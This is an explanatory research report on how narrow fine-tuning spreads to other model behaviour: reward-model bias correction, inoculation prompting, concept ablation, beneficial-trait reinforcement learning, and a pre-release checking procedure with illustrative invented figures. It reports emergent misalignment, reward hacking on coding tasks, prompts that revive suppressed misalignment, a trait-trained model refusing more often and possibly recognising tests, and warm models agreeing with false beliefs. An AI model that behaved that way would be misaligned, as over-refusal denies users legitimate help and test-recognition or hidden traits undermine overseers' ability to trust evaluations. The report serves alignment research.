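If a reward model has learned an unwanted preference, a developer can train it further on comparisons that count against that preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, which they still labeled as rejected. Training on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and scores on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

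The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had already favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery less, so training against these features made the models favor them too little. A developer therefore has to measure how much people like a feature, as well as whether the reward model favors it.

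OpenAI's response to the goblins shows that the timing of a correction matters. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. That removed the setting in which the habit was strongest, but it didn't retrain the model. For future training, the company removed the reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so its only correction was the instruction in Codex not to mention creatures. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back, so the preference was still in the weights.

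OpenAI's report gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the correction. Filtering should work better for goblins than for most values, because a search for "goblin" finds nearly every mention. No list of words would find the political slant in the answers about portfolio allocation that Graham and colleagues report.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting trains a model on examples that include an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. One experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and entirely in capitals, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". After training, the model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

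The paper's explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is little left to learn. The gradient rule gives the same result, because a training step raises a feature's log-odds in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model would already produce the feature. Suppose the model writes Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 98% with it. The instruction then reduces 1 − P from 0.99 to 0.02. It doesn't mention capitals, so training still pushes strongly towards them.

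In another experiment, the model learned to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Nothing in the data was harmful, but the model also began to give misaligned answers on other subjects. This didn't happen after training on popular tastes. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples substantially reduced the misaligned answers, and the model still acquired the unpopular tastes. This is close to what a developer trying to train a narrow preference would want.

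The wording of the instruction matters. In the experiments on insecure code, an instruction that described the flaw worked, while a similar one that only mentioned writing code did not. For right-leaning economics, "You are a conservative" would probably suppress the economic opinions along with their spread to other topics. An instruction to be conservative on everything except economics might suppress only the spread. Graham and colleagues tried only mixing to contain the spread, so testing such instructions would be a useful next step.

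Prompts can also often bring the trait back after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues found that the training instruction brought misalignment back, as did harmless instructions of a similar form and even some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the training answers came from the model itself or included reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive the behaviour best when they put the model into an internal state like the one it had in training. Similarity in wording was a less reliable predictor, so a list of forbidden phrases would miss some of these prompts.

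Researchers have tried several ways to close this gap. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds clean answers under other prompts, including prompts that negate the instruction, and reports more leakage when either of two kinds of negation is missing. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. In one version, misaligned answers outside the trained subject fell from 41% to 17%. On average, models inoculated this way did about as well outside that subject as models with ordinary inoculation.

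In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. They first train the token to stand for the unwanted trait while the rest of the model stays frozen, then use it as the instruction during fine-tuning, and finally delete it. They tested this on a Qwen model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. When the model had been inoculated with the English instruction and clean examples had been added, typing that instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time. When it had been inoculated with the new token, typing the English instruction produced them 0.1% of the time.

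In an OLMo model, the token also suppressed part of a trait the training was supposed to teach, and it didn't work for sycophancy. Africa and Holmes conclude that the token hides the behaviour without deleting it. They also tested a method that sends the unwanted learning into separate weights and then removes those weights. This method leaked less than the token, but in two of three models it lost more of the wanted trait. Despite these weaknesses, inoculation is already in commercial use. Africa and Holmes cite Anthropic's reports that it used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

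In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, the trainer finds a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the unwanted concept. The trainer removes that direction during training, using the same calculation that Chand and colleagues used against bias, and restores it afterwards. The model can't use the concept to fit the data while the direction is removed, so it should learn to fit the data another way. It is difficult to find a direction that carries the unwanted spread to related concepts but not the target change. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a similar intervention removed both.

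### Training on good traits so that they spread

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tried to use the spread that this report has so far treated as a fault. They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model then wrote conversations that each test a trait in a domain, with criteria for grading the answer. In one, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids a risky update to the whole fleet.

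These conversations replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning dataset. The comparison model started from the same point and trained for as long on ordinary data alone. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception, reward hacking and medical advice. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It was significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

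The best evidence of spread comes from a model whose 5% consisted only of health conversations. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly. For instance, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model didn't improve significantly on any of ten tests, so the subjects of the conversations can't explain the gains.

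Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned a trait-trained model to give bad medical advice, and did the same to a model that had had no reinforcement learning. Averaging their figures gives these falls in score:

| | No reinforcement learning | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Two health tests (target) | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Three tests of broader alignment | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Spillover ratio | 1.12 | 0.40 |

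The trait-trained model still got much worse at giving medical advice, but the damage spread far less to other subjects. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so, as the paper acknowledges, reinforcement learning of any kind might have had this effect. A model trained on ordinary reinforcement learning data would be the right baseline.

There are other reasons for caution about the gains. The trait-trained model refused more often than the comparison model, in 24% of cases rather than 13% on the alignment tests, and in 2.7% rather than 1.5% of everyday conversations. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement, since the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests among questions that both models answered. It might also have learned to recognise tests. On 16 tests built from real user traffic, it improved by only 3.6 points on average. Its software engineering also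 improved, from 23% to 31% on one benchmark, so some of the gain may come from being more capable or more careful in general.

Whether the other tests are neighbours is also debatable. Honesty about a medical study and honesty about a coding shortcut may be the same trait, in which case the training aimed at both. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and suggest that good behaviour may depend on a small number of underlying tendencies. Their data gives that idea only modest support. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between pairs of alignment tests was 0.11, which is higher than chance would produce but too low to treat good conduct as a single quantity.

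### Do explained principles spread further than rules?

Anthropic and OpenAI also rely on this spread when they describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. One reason it gives is that a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that doesn't serve the person, might generalise that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises its guidance around five values and drops much of the detailed advice on style, because more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover.

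Teaching a model the reason for a preference could also help limit its spread, as in the example of tea praised for its caffeine. A model that has learned why it should recommend professional help, and uses that reason, can omit the recommendation when the reason doesn't apply. Whether models learn and use reasons in this way needs testing.

The most relevant evidence is *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov and colleagues (2026). According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, training on documents that explain the reasons for good behaviour improved results on new alignment tests more than training on demonstrations alone, and some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. But explanatory documents differ from demonstrations in format as well as in giving reasons. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same principles in the same format and include the reasons for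 only one. OpenAI's trait experiment doesn't settle whether giving reasons helps, because it rewarded behaviour in particular situations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* calls that approach fundamentally different from Anthropic's.

### When is spread worth having?

A developer should want a preference to spread if they would be happy to see it in every setting it might reach. Honesty about coding errors meets this standard, but an opinion on capital gains tax does not, because it might spread to opinions on prisons, which people who agree about the tax may not share. Conduct is therefore usually a better candidate for broad training than opinions or tastes. Even conduct that seems desirable everywhere, such as warmth, can have bad effects. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, warmer models also agreed more with false beliefs.

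The two aims also belong to different people. The company that builds a model wants good traits to reach situations it never thought of and to survive later training. A customer who fine-tunes the model for one purpose wants everything else to stay as it was. The bad medical advice experiment suggests that achieving the company's aim could also help the customer, since the model trained to have good traits changed less outside medicine. Nobody has shown that this holds for a harmless opinion about taxes.

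Persistence is a drawback if the company has chosen the wrong trait, because the same training could make the mistake harder to correct. Jagadeesh and colleagues found some reassuring evidence. A prompt to be careful and helpful with medical questions improved the trait-trained model as much as the comparison model, while prompts to be harmful affected it less. But this result may not apply to correcting a mistaken value, because the model may respond to the correction as it would to harmful training.

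### Checking a narrow change before release

Suppose a railway company fine-tunes a chatbot on 200 answers that recommend trains over planes for journeys of under 600 kilometres. The answers praise comfort and arrival in the city centre, and don't mention emissions. The company wants no other preference to change.

A company that trains a model to prefer trains should write its test questions before training and decide which shifts it would accept. Coaches are a near neighbour of trains, because both are public transport. Planes are the opposite, and the company has to ask about them on routes where no train is available. A question about a higher petrol tax tests whether the model has picked up the views of a typical rail enthusiast. Questions about crosswords and jigsaws are a control.

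The company then needs models for comparison. Besides the original, it trains one copy on neutral answers to the same 200 questions, which describe both options without recommending either, and another on answers that recommend planes in the same tone. These invented results show what each comparison contributes:

| Choice (percentages are for the first option) | Original | Neutral | Pro-train | Pro-plane | Spillover ratio |
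|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train or plane, 400 km (target) | 55% | 54% | 88% | 20% | |
| Coach or car | 40% | 41% | 52% | 30% | 0.32 |
| Plane or ferry to an island | 70% | 69% | 66% | 74% | −0.12 |
| Higher or lower petrol tax | 58% | 51% | 60% | 42% | 0.26 |
| Crossword or jigsaw | 50% | 57% | 57% | 58% | −0.01 |

The ratio compares the pro-train and pro-plane models, as in the spreadsheet experiment. The preference has clearly spread to coaches, and the company may or may not want that.

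The petrol tax result is the most likely to be missed, because the pro-train model differs from the original by only 2 points and would pass a simple before-and-after test. Neutral training lowered support for the tax by 7 points and recommending trains raised it by 9. These effects nearly cancel out here, but they may not in the next version of the data. The control has the reverse problem. Its ratio is close to zero because the slant of the answers had no effect, but all three fine-tuned models moved 7 or 8 points from the original. Something about the fine-tuning in general, perhaps the length or format of the answers, caused this shift.

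The company needs a large enough sample to tell these shifts from chance. If each model answers 1,000 different questions of each kind, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Shifts of 7 or 9 points are then very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 3-point fall for planes relative to the neutral model could be. Repeating the training with other seeds would show whether the larger shifts recur.

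The company should also ask the same questions in open conversation and in prompts that look like its training data, such as a request from a traveller planning a weekend in another city. The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a hidden change would appear there. If support for the petrol tax rises in these settings, the company could add the original model's answers about the tax to the training data and train again. The next check would then need new questions, for example about motorways or airport expansion, because the model would have been trained on the old ones.
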